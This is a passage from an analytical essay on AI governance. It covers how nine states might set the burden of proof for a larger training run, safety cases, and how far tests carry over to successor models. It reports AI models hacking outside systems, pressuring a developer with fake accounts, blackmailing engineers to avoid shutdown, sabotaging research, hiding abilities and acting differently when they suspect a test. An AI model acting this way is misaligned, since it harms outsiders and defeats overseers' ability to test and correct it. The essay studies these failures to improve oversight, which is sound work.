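Removing the rival does not reduce *d* to zero, because the agreement might still collapse after a change of leader or a quarrel about something else. Plan A's advocates reported that war games of such agreements often ended that way. But a collapse does not lose the whole prize, because the race that follows might still end well. Suppose it would end well 60 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent if the agreement lasts the year. Waiting is then still slightly better with a 5 per cent yearly chance of collapse, at 0.904 against 0.900, and the break-even chance is about 6 per cent. The nine should therefore multiply the chance of collapse by the share of the prize it would destroy. That share grows if the world keeps building chips during the wait, as Forethought argued in its critique of Plan A, because a later race would be faster and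 more dangerous.

Covert projects and better algorithms matter more each year. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that pace, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic research, but AI could speed it up. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that, based on what it expects of future models, it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. If the halving time fell to four months, the project with a tenth of the compute would need only thirteen months.

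The danger from covert projects therefore starts low and rises, whereas the model assumes a constant *d*. This strengthens the case for the first years of waiting and weakens it for the later ones. Carlsmith similarly thinks the early years are the easiest to secure and the most valuable for alignment research. A regime could extend this period by tightening its compute limits as algorithms improve. It could also search for secret research, but he finds the surveillance needed to be nearly certain of catching it frightening in itself, and worries that any body strong enough to restrain the great powers could abuse its strength.

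Waiting to build superintelligence prolongs the world's exposure to other existential risks. Carlsmith puts the risk from causes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed all of that risk, waiting another year would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by slightly more than a tenth of a percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. But the risk from other causes may be rising, as AI makes it easier to design dangerous pathogens.

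Bostrom's paper focuses on what people alive today stand to lose. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it works, medicine holds everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy is about 1,400 years. If the probability that everyone dies is *x*, launching raises life expectancy whenever 1,400(1 − *x*) is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, *x* would have to be below one in three.

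That comparison is between going now and never going. When Bostrom lets the date vary, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. The result depends heavily on the assumed death rate during the wait. Bostrom uses 2.5 per cent a year, the inverse of a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. Carlsmith uses 0.75 per cent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. In the example above, where research removes a fifth of the risk each year, it is best to go immediately at Bostrom's rate and to wait five years at Carlsmith's. Carlsmith's rate is better for a short pause because today's population will die faster as it ages, so a constant rate based on remaining life expectancy overstates deaths in the first few years.

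Bostrom leaves future generations out on purpose, but in a reply under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he would not argue that this is correct. For someone who counts future people equally, today's deaths are a small part of what is at stake, and *d* comes mostly from failed agreements and other existential risks. Bostrom showed in 2003 that very long delays can then be worthwhile if they make survival more likely. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds the accelerationist conclusion abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from haste than a younger reader, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

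Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and less time to wait for a safer one. Most citizens of the nine founding states live longer and more comfortably than most of humanity, so their governments may see less harm in delay than people elsewhere do. This does not show that the world's poor would choose an early launch, and nobody in these models asks them. The nine could reduce the conflict by spending heavily on medical research with the AI they already have. Bostrom accepts that if such work greatly slowed ageing, people could reasonably wait much longer for superintelligence.

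In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but adds a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The planner should stop once the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is ten. Jones starts this value at six, and it rises as people get richer because extra consumption matters less to them. If a doubling of income always brings the same gain in welfare, the value reaches ten when people are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, with a total extinction risk of about one in three. If welfare levels off somewhat faster, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

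Greater wealth alone is therefore a poor reason for already rich countries to take large risks. As Bostrom notes, Jones also finds that the planner will tolerate far more risk if AI lowers death rates. A person can go on enjoying extra years of life after extra consumption has lost much of its value. Jones's basic model leaves out safety research, so his planner learns nothing by waiting and can only decide when to stop.

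Together, these harms suggest that the premise that delay does little damage is true for a few years and doubtful after that. If the nine give future generations much weight, the largest part of *d* is probably the chance that their own agreement fails. They can partly control that chance, and every improvement in the treaty's stability justifies a stricter standard of proof.

### How company rules depend on competitors

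Companies' own safety rules show how rivals affect the burden of proof. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and eleven others have followed. In the original version, Anthropic (2023) committed to pausing whenever its ability to scale outran its safety procedures. It assessed the danger of its models against a world without other advanced AI. It explained in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own.

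By May 2025, Anthropic's scaling policy included a footnote under which the company might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. Its reasoning was that its models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered them, it would acknowledge how high the total risk was and press the US government to regulate.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), first issued in February, is built around this problem. Its July text separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that he did not think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead",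 a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

An appendix lists Anthropic's remaining commitments. If Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development as long as necessary to get one, unless it loses its lead. If all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their precautions, delaying development if necessary. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will try to match it but will not necessarily delay development to do so.

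People disagree about how much of a change this was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. A commenter on the post quoted an earlier description of such policies, in which a developer delays "if needed", and thought it odd to read an exception for rivals into those words. Both points are fair, because the exception was there but many readers had taken the policy as a promise to stop. An international agreement should state openly any such exception and who may invoke it.

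A joint project without rivals could not use competition as an excuse for weaker commitments. Anthropic promises that, in that position, it would demand a strong argument and wait for it. A company that defends weaker commitments by pointing to its competitors has in effect conceded that a developer without competitors should meet a stricter standard.

Under Anthropic's rule, the promise to delay on account of a lead also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, so it does not bind in doubtful cases. The nine should reverse this burden of proof. Anyone who wants to relax the standard because of a secret project should have to show that the project probably exists and how far it has got. Otherwise the standard could be relaxed because of a rival that does not exist. A project may also fail to slow down when its rival turns out to be imaginary. American investigators found strong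 evidence in November 1944 that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project because of it.

Developers can sometimes slow down even in a race. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The July policy had allowed for such a step. But pausing a release is easier than pausing training, because the company can keep developing the models and using them internally.

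### When nobody can meet the standard

Advocates of faster development object that a heavy burden of proof may amount to a permanent ban. If the nine demand proof that a new kind of mind is safe before anyone has built it, developers may never be able to provide that proof. Bostrom warns of a pause that "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or that governments keep extending without ever deciding to make it permanent. Carlsmith, who favours restraint, also warns against demanding a formal proof or near-total consensus, because the world faces other risks while it waits.

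Drug regulation shows that a heavy burden of proof need not block all new products. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market, yet the FDA approves around fifty new ones in a typical year. Makers know what evidence they must provide and can collect it in small trials before selling the drug widely. Likewise, an AI developer who cannot justify a tenfold increase in compute may be able to justify a doubling and learn something from it.

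The nine could also require the developers to prove that the harm from waiting another year would outweigh the reduction in risk from that year's research. The developers might meet that test even if some risk was certain to remain. Carlsmith wants decisions to weigh marginal harms and benefits in this way. With his figure of 0.1 per cent a year, the test would still be strict, and in the table it would allow developers to go ahead only when the risk is down to 0.4 per cent.

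Used alone, though, the comparison rewards a lack of progress on safety. Suppose the risk is 40 per cent and alignment research has stalled. Waiting would not lower the risk, so under the formula the nine should go ahead now. A developer could even obtain approval by neglecting safety research and then reporting that more time would not help. This happens because the formula gives no value to staying with the AI that already exists. If the nine think that such a future is worth a share *v* of the prize, they should go ahead only if 1 − *p* is greater than *v*. Bostrom is willing to accept very high risks because his *v* is tiny, since 40 years is less than 3 per cent of 1,400. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish for centuries without superintelligence, and could still build it later, will choose a much larger *v*.

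The regime therefore needs an absolute limit on risk as well as the comparison with waiting. If the developers remain above the limit year after year, the nine could put more money and compute into alignment, develop narrower systems that do particular jobs without pursuing goals of their own, or look for ways to make human researchers more capable. Carlsmith expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade. He also thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, and that no ban would hold forever.

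A refusal should also create duties for the people who refuse. The regime could require them to name the missing evidence, say what result would change their minds, and review the decision after a fixed period. If they missed the deadline, the run would still be forbidden, because automatic approval would reward anyone who could stall the review. But they would have to defend the refusal again in public, and impossible demands would become easier to recognise.

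Better drafting cannot remove the problem of secrecy. To prove that a model will be safe, developers may have to show reviewers the algorithms behind it. Carlsmith fears that reviewers from competing states would pass the algorithms on, and that covert projects would use them to catch up. Demanding fuller proof could therefore raise *d* while lowering *p*. The nine are mostly old allies and could probably accept that risk, but this would be much harder in a regime that included both the United States and China.

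## Safety cases as the argument for going ahead

If the burden of proof lies with developers, they need a way to present that proof. Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a safety case, and several AI companies have promised to write one, or something similar, for future models that cross certain capability thresholds. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and they have since spread to offshore oil, cars, hospitals and tall buildings.

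### From top claim to evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about one system in one setting, for instance that a model will not escape from a particular data centre. Its writers state their assumptions about the setting and divide the claim into sub-claims until each is small enough for evidence to support it. At every division, they have to explain why the sub-claims together establish the larger claim. If they say that a model could do serious harm only by escaping, planting malicious code or falsifying research, they also need to argue that no fourth route exists. A good safety case also lists "defeaters", which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence, and includes an answer to each one.

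A test report contains results but no argument for going ahead. It might record that the nine's current model completed 30,000 trials without sabotaging anyone's work. A safety case has to explain why the model would behave the same way outside the trials, and why its behaviour helps predict that of a successor trained with ten times the compute.

With a checklist, the regulator decides in advance which measures are enough, and the developer shows that it has taken them. In a safety case, the developer has to argue that its measures are enough. This suits frontier AI because nobody can yet write a complete checklist, but it also gives developers much more room to argue badly.

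### Six steps and four kinds of argument

The usual starting point for AI is Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. They wrote mainly about putting AI systems to use, inside a company or outside it, and noted that developers could adapt the framework to decisions about training. It has six steps:

1. Define the decision and the whole system, including the AI models, the other software and the people around them.
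2. List the unacceptable outcomes in concrete terms, such as "the weights leave the project's servers".
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into subsystems, such as one AI agent and the program that monitors it.
5. Estimate the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Estimate the risk that subsystems cause one together.

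The last step matters because large numbers of AIs can do things that one cannot. A thousand copies might all try to break out before the staff could respond to the first attempt, or they might pool their knowledge to design a weapon that none could design alone.

Clymer and colleagues explain four kinds of argument using the analogy of an owner arguing that a diamond is safe from a robber. In an argument from inability, the owner might point out that the robber is an infant who can't yet walk. A control argument claims that restrictions would stop an AI from causing a catastrophe that it might otherwise be able to cause. In an argument from trustworthiness, the robber could take the diamond but won't, perhaps because he is firmly committed to obeying the law. In an argument from deference, the owner might hire a security firm and take its manager's word that the diamond is safe. The AI version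 relies on the advice of other AIs whose judgement is at least as good as that of human officials.

### Why inability arguments run out

To argue from inability, testers list the ways an AI could cause a catastrophe and design a harmless "proxy task" for each. For example, answering basic questions about a biological weapon might stand in for building one. If the AI fails the proxy tasks even after training on examples of how to do them, the testers infer that it could not do the real tasks. They also have to argue that they have thought of roughly as many strategies as an attacker would.

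Clymer and colleagues rate this kind of argument as practical and potentially very strong, but say it scales poorly to more capable systems. An AI that could do half of a rich country's cognitive work would probably also be able to earn money and copy itself across the internet, because useful and dangerous skills overlap. In March 2024 they wrote that existing AI seemed utterly incapable of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. But two years later, AI agents hacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests.

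Inability arguments are particularly awkward for a project that aims to scale, because each successful step produces a more capable model and so weakens the argument for the next step. A more capable model may also be able to fail a proxy task on purpose, which makes failures less reassuring. The developers can allow for some of this by showing a wide margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, but scaling narrows that margin.

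The developers then have to argue that the model is trustworthy, which is harder because the claim covers situations that nobody has tested. Some failures are so rare that they appear only in real use. Clymer and colleagues suggest arranging several AIs so that a disaster would require them all to fail at once, much as car makers give each wheel its own brakes. This depends on the AIs failing independently, so it would not work if they were all waiting for the same opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues expected that ruling this out with confidence for advanced AI would take fundamental research advances.

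Deferring to AI advisers does not avoid the problem, since the developers must first show that the advisers are trustworthy. The nine should still watch for such deference, because their present model already helps with research, and the staff might naturally ask it whether its successor will be safe.

### A sketch based on debate

The most detailed attempt at a trustworthiness argument comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI agent, slightly better than people, that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection for, say, 12 hours, and does one or two weeks' worth of human work in that time. It sends out something like a research paper, and the staff then reset the data centre.

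The developers train the agent through debate. Two AIs argue over the answer to a question, a judge picks the winner, and training reinforces whatever the winner did. The judge is a program that imitates human judgement. The hope is that an AI can point out flaws that people would never find unaided, so that honesty becomes the winning strategy. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
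2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small in use, because the developers keep judging and retraining the agent as it works.
4. Errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the agent deliberately avoids certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them, and nobody yet knows how to rule this out. The second is doubtful if a dishonest debater can win with an argument whose flaw neither side has the computing power to find. Buhl and colleagues hope that a newer form of debate solves this, but it also assumes that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates would not change the result. In the diagram of their safety case, the box for evidence supporting that assumption is blank.

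The fourth claim rests on comparing the number of errors the agent is likely to make with the number that sabotage requires. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, or about 10. If successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions and the errors are random, the chance of sabotage in a session is less than one in a million. If sabotage takes only 5 bad actions, the chance is about 97 per cent.

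Errors may not be random, though. UK AISI notes in its research agenda that the worst case is an AI that can choose when to fail. Over 100 sessions of 1,000 actions each, an average error rate of 1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions, enough for an agent to work honestly in 99 sessions and take only harmful actions in the other. Continual retraining and resetting the data centre are meant to prevent such a burst, so the calculation depends on those safeguards working.

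Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They wrote it partly to find out what is missing. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how the team breaks a headline claim into separate research problems that specialists can work on in parallel. A gap in a safety case is therefore useful to researchers, but a regime can't approve a training run on the basis of a case that still has one.

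### A partial case for the run at 10^28 FLOP

The nine's developers could adapt this work to their request. They might claim that training the successor to the first checkpoint, inside the project's own data centres, carries less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The present model has written part of the training code. The table shows a first attempt at the main branches.

| Sub-claim | Evidence the developers might offer | Possible defeater |
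|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot steal the weights during the run | Attempted thefts by a hired team | A real thief has help from inside |
| The present model has not corrupted its successor's training | Sabotage tests, debate training, human review of code samples | The model recognises the tests, or hides a flaw too small for reviewers to notice |
| Until the checkpoint, the successor will be too weak to escape | Tests of the present model, trends across smaller models | Abilities jump suddenly |
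| If its abilities do jump, staff will notice and stop the run | Frequent short tests, rehearsed shutdowns | The successor hides its abilities |
| No other route leads to catastrophe | A search for threats by outside experts | Someone names a missing route |

Researchers can already gather some of this evidence. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether frontier models sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in an AI company.

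Even with excellent test results, the claim about corrupted training is weak. The debate sketch tolerates errors because sabotaging a research paper takes many bad actions, but a single well-placed change to training code might shape everything the successor learns. The developers would have to show that such a change would be detected by the checkpoint, or stop using the present model for the most sensitive code. The second option would slow them down, but it would replace a claim about the model's character with a claim about who wrote which files, which the nine could check.

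The two claims about the successor's abilities could both fail for the same reason. If the successor learns to hide what it can do, the staff may see a smooth trend and uneventful tests until it is too late. The developers should therefore not present the tests as an independent backup for the forecast.

### How doubt accumulates

A safety case can be weak even when every step looks good. If an argument needs three independent premises and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is 0.95^3, or about 86 per cent. With the same likelihood for each premise, the figure would be 77 per cent for the five claims in the table and 60 per cent for ten premises. To meet a standard of proof of 99.9 per cent, each of ten premises would have to be 99.99 per cent certain.

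The 60 per cent is the chance that the argument holds, and the run may be safe even if the argument for it fails. It is also only as good as the assumption of independence. Clymer and colleagues give the general rule:

P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B)

P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. The chance that all ten premises are true is 95 per cent if they must be either all true or all false, and 50 per cent if at most one can be false.

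Dependence does more damage when one argument is supposed to back up another. Their rule for two arguments, either of which would be enough, is:

P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A | not B)] × [1 − P(B)]

Buhl and colleagues hope that several imperfect arguments might together make a decent case, and they rightly say that the arguments must be independent. If two independent arguments are each 80 per cent likely to be sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96 per cent. But if both assume that the model is not hiding its abilities, the failure of one might lower the other's chance of being sound to 30 per cent, and the combined figure would then be 86 per cent.

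These formulas are sound, but people may put unreliable numbers into them. A NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. It found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice, and some gave implausible ones. Usually, the only support for a method was a single example in which the answer looked reasonable. The nine should therefore use the arithmetic to find the premises that matter most and to reject a chain that is plainly too long, but they should not rely on a final figure, such as 99.9 per cent, that comes from multiplying guesses.

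### What assurance researchers object to

Safety case specialists have begun to criticize how AI researchers use the method. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues, three researchers at York, argued that alignment researchers had borrowed the name and prestige of the safety case but not enough of the method. Their main objection is that AI researchers mostly write about justifying a finished model, whereas engineers begin a safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and passing the final tests is only part of the evidence.

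They found faults in the arguments too. One published template goes straight from test results to the claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why those results are enough. They also dislike the suggestion by Clymer and colleagues that regulators turn safety cases into hard standards where possible, since a safety case is supposed to fit its context and change with it.

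The complaint about timing applies especially to the nine, who have to decide before the successor exists. Their developers should be able to explain the choices that come before training, such as which dangerous material they removed from the data. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a design that performs better but reasons in a way people cannot read. A safety case begun after the developers had settled on such a design would probably treat the design as fixed, when choosing another might have been safest.

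Their own alternative is less convincing on extreme risks. They admit that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing extinction, the severity would appear infinite. They answer with a principle from British safety law, under which the people responsible must reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is disproportionate and the work can never stop, and if it is finite, someone still has to decide how large it is. The nine would still need the absolute limit on risk and the comparison with waiting, and a better safety case would not supply either.

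### The Nimrod inquiry

An older objection is that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook flaws. The standard example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had an official safety case that had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

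The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) recalls that the ministry left the safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrods had helped to write it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation, although it did not properly address 40 per cent of the risks, including the one that killed the crew. The inquiry blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years (quoted in Aerossurance, *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

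The nine could easily repeat some of this. The developers know the system best and want the run to go ahead, like the manufacturers who wrote the Nimrod case. If the present model has worked for a year without trouble, everyone will be tempted to treat the document as a formality.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised the whole approach in several papers, including *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. An author who must prove that a system is safe notices the evidence that fits and interprets doubtful results favourably. Reviewers may not notice what is missing, because they follow the document through the hazards its author thought of. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*,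 reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was a bad one. Haddon-Cave's inquiry found that a careful case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash, and he calls safety cases invaluable. That is a fair defence of the idea, but a method that busy people regularly apply badly is a poor safeguard unless something forces them to apply it well. Haddon-Cave also noted that an earlier inquiry into a British rail crash had heard many of the same complaints.

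Another reply is that other methods are no less biased. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, pointed out that some companies present the same evidence for the same equipment under safety-case rules and under the rules for civil aircraft. He saw no systematic difference in how people assessed it. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) rejected the criticism that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but found the worry about confirmation bias credible. They added that for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work or are worth the cost. Habli is also one of the York researchers who now accuse the AI field of writing its safety cases too late.

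### Arguing against the case

The best remedy is to have someone argue against the safety case. Haddon-Cave wanted the military to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would focus on managing dangers instead of assuming safety. Clymer and colleagues go further, proposing to put the AI "on trial". The developers would write a safety case, a competent outside group would write a risk case against it, and the two sides would answer each other before anyone decides. Regulators would fund the critics so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

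The York researchers are sceptical. Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and Feakins and colleagues say that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, even though it had accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But the rejection of a replacement is only weak evidence against adding a risk case, written by different people, alongside the safety case. The nine have good reason to want one, because the developers' incentives are lopsided and an error may be permanent. They could refuse to consider an application until the developers had answered the risk case in writing, point by point.

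Critics work faster if they know where to look. The developers could rate their confidence in each claim, explain the rating, and mark every defeater as answered, still open or accepted as a risk. Rough ratings are enough. A claim rated "moderate" that the whole argument depends on deserves more of the critics' time than a dozen rated "high" that hardly matter.

None of this helps if the people deciding don't understand what they read. Barrett and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that a decision-maker demonstrate her grasp of the argument, and that a second document be added to the safety case. This document must show that the argument is coherent, that it rests on evidence, that its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and that it either agrees with what outsiders know or explains why it doesn't. They found the search for simplifications and for outside disagreement the most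 valuable additions to existing practice. In the nine's case, the simplifications would include treating the five claims as independent and assuming that abilities rise smoothly with compute.

They also expect that no single person will understand everything in the most critical decisions. Each of the nine delegations could master one branch of the case and look for flaws in it. At least one delegation would then have to study the connections between branches, because a model that hides its abilities would make both the forecast and the tests unreliable, and specialists in only one of them might miss the problem.

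## What today's evidence can show about the next model

The nine can test only the present model, so to approve its successor they need an argument that the results will still hold after a tenfold increase in compute. That argument is fairly safe for some measures of capability. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how the company predicted parts of the model's performance from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. This was possible because some measures, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text, improve smoothly as compute grows, but nobody has found a comparable rule for alignment.

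More tests of the present model won't establish whether good behaviour carries over to a successor, because each generation provides only one trial of that. If it had carried over five times in a row, and the five cases were independent, the nine could still be 95 per cent confident only that it fails to carry over less than 45 per cent of the time. They could learn more from each generation by having developers write down, before every run, how they expect the new model to behave. A developer that had badly misjudged the present model would then find it harder to sound certain about the next.

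### How far clean tests go

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. So 3,000 clean trials show only that the model probably fails less than once in 1,000. If it then carries out a million tasks inside the project, that limit still allows 1,000 failures. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would, after 3,000 clean trials, give the next 3,000 only an even chance of being clean as well.

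The trials also have to differ from one another. If the testers wrote 100 scenarios and ran 30 slight variations of each, they may have learned little more than they would have from 100 trials, and the limit could be as high as 3 per cent.

The limit rises further if the testers overlook some failures. If they notice only half, 3,000 apparently clean trials show a rate below 0.2 per cent. They can estimate the share they miss by planting failures and counting how many they find. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits could catch a model that it had trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that sabotages work subtly would be harder to catch.

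A failure rate also depends on the conditions of the test. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought its Claude models might have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems, about one for every 47,000 transcripts. A fourth turned up in August among relevant transcripts that the search had missed. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

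The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a very different rate when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

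The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the models and the threshold for counting an incident differ. Still, it would be hard to guess a rate of one in five from a rate of one in 47,000. Small tests can also miss common failures. At the rate UK AISI found, a test of ten runs would have shown no failures about one time in ten.

### Models that suspect a test

When Anthropic released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November 2026, it rated the risk from misalignment as low. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety report, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating but describes how the company reaches such ratings as "vibes". Anthropic gathers a great deal of data, finds the new model moderately more capable than the last, and decides whether it has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz thinks this usually leads to good decisions. On biological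 threats, though, he doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump, which is the kind of warning the nine would need.

The tests behind a low rating can also be weaker evidence if the model recognises them as tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This evaluation awareness weakens the evidence only if it changes the model's behaviour, so the nine need to know how often it does.

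Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested is connected to its choices. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Among Anthropic's models, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, Claude Opus 5.5 in 36 per cent and Claude Opus 5 in 32 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says almost nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

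How much we can learn from clean tests depends heavily on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, and it does so in 96 per cent of the nine's 3,000 clean trials. Only the other 120 trials show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 2.5 per cent. If it suspects a test in only 43 per cent of trials, 1,710 remain and the limit is about 0.18 per cent. Both limits assume that the remaining trials are typical, but the model may be least suspicious in cases that offer no temptation to misbehave.

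Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt UK AISI's test as a simulation to find out why the model had attacked real people. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated as part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

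The belief in a simulation therefore looks at least partly like an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The nine should adopt this rule, even though it gives failures more weight than passes. A pass means little when a model suspects it is being tested, because it has an obvious reason to behave well, but a model that attacks people because it has convinced itself they are unreal is still dangerous.

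Newer models did better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the newer models may have noticed that they were being tested. The nine would need to know which, because better training might also help the successor, whereas a successor that is even quicker to recognise tests could score well on every test and behave worse in use.

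### Whether alignment training carries over

The developers will probably promise to give the successor the alignment training that worked on the present model. Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 shows how this can fail. Almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary conversations, which had been enough while people mainly used Claude for chat. When researchers gave the model tools and placed it in fictional dilemmas, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) largely attributes this behavior to the mismatch between the training conversations and the new kind of work. A tenfold step could create a similar mismatch, since the developers would want the successor to do things no present model can.

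They then tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three tests in which it could blackmail people, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 3% |
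| The same method with almost three times as much data | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves, with 28 times less data | About 1% |

The advice examples were very different from the tests, since they contained only conversations in which the user faced the dilemma. Yet training on them worked as well as training on the largest set of imitation tests, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs helped too, and the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Some alignment training evidently carries over to very different situations.

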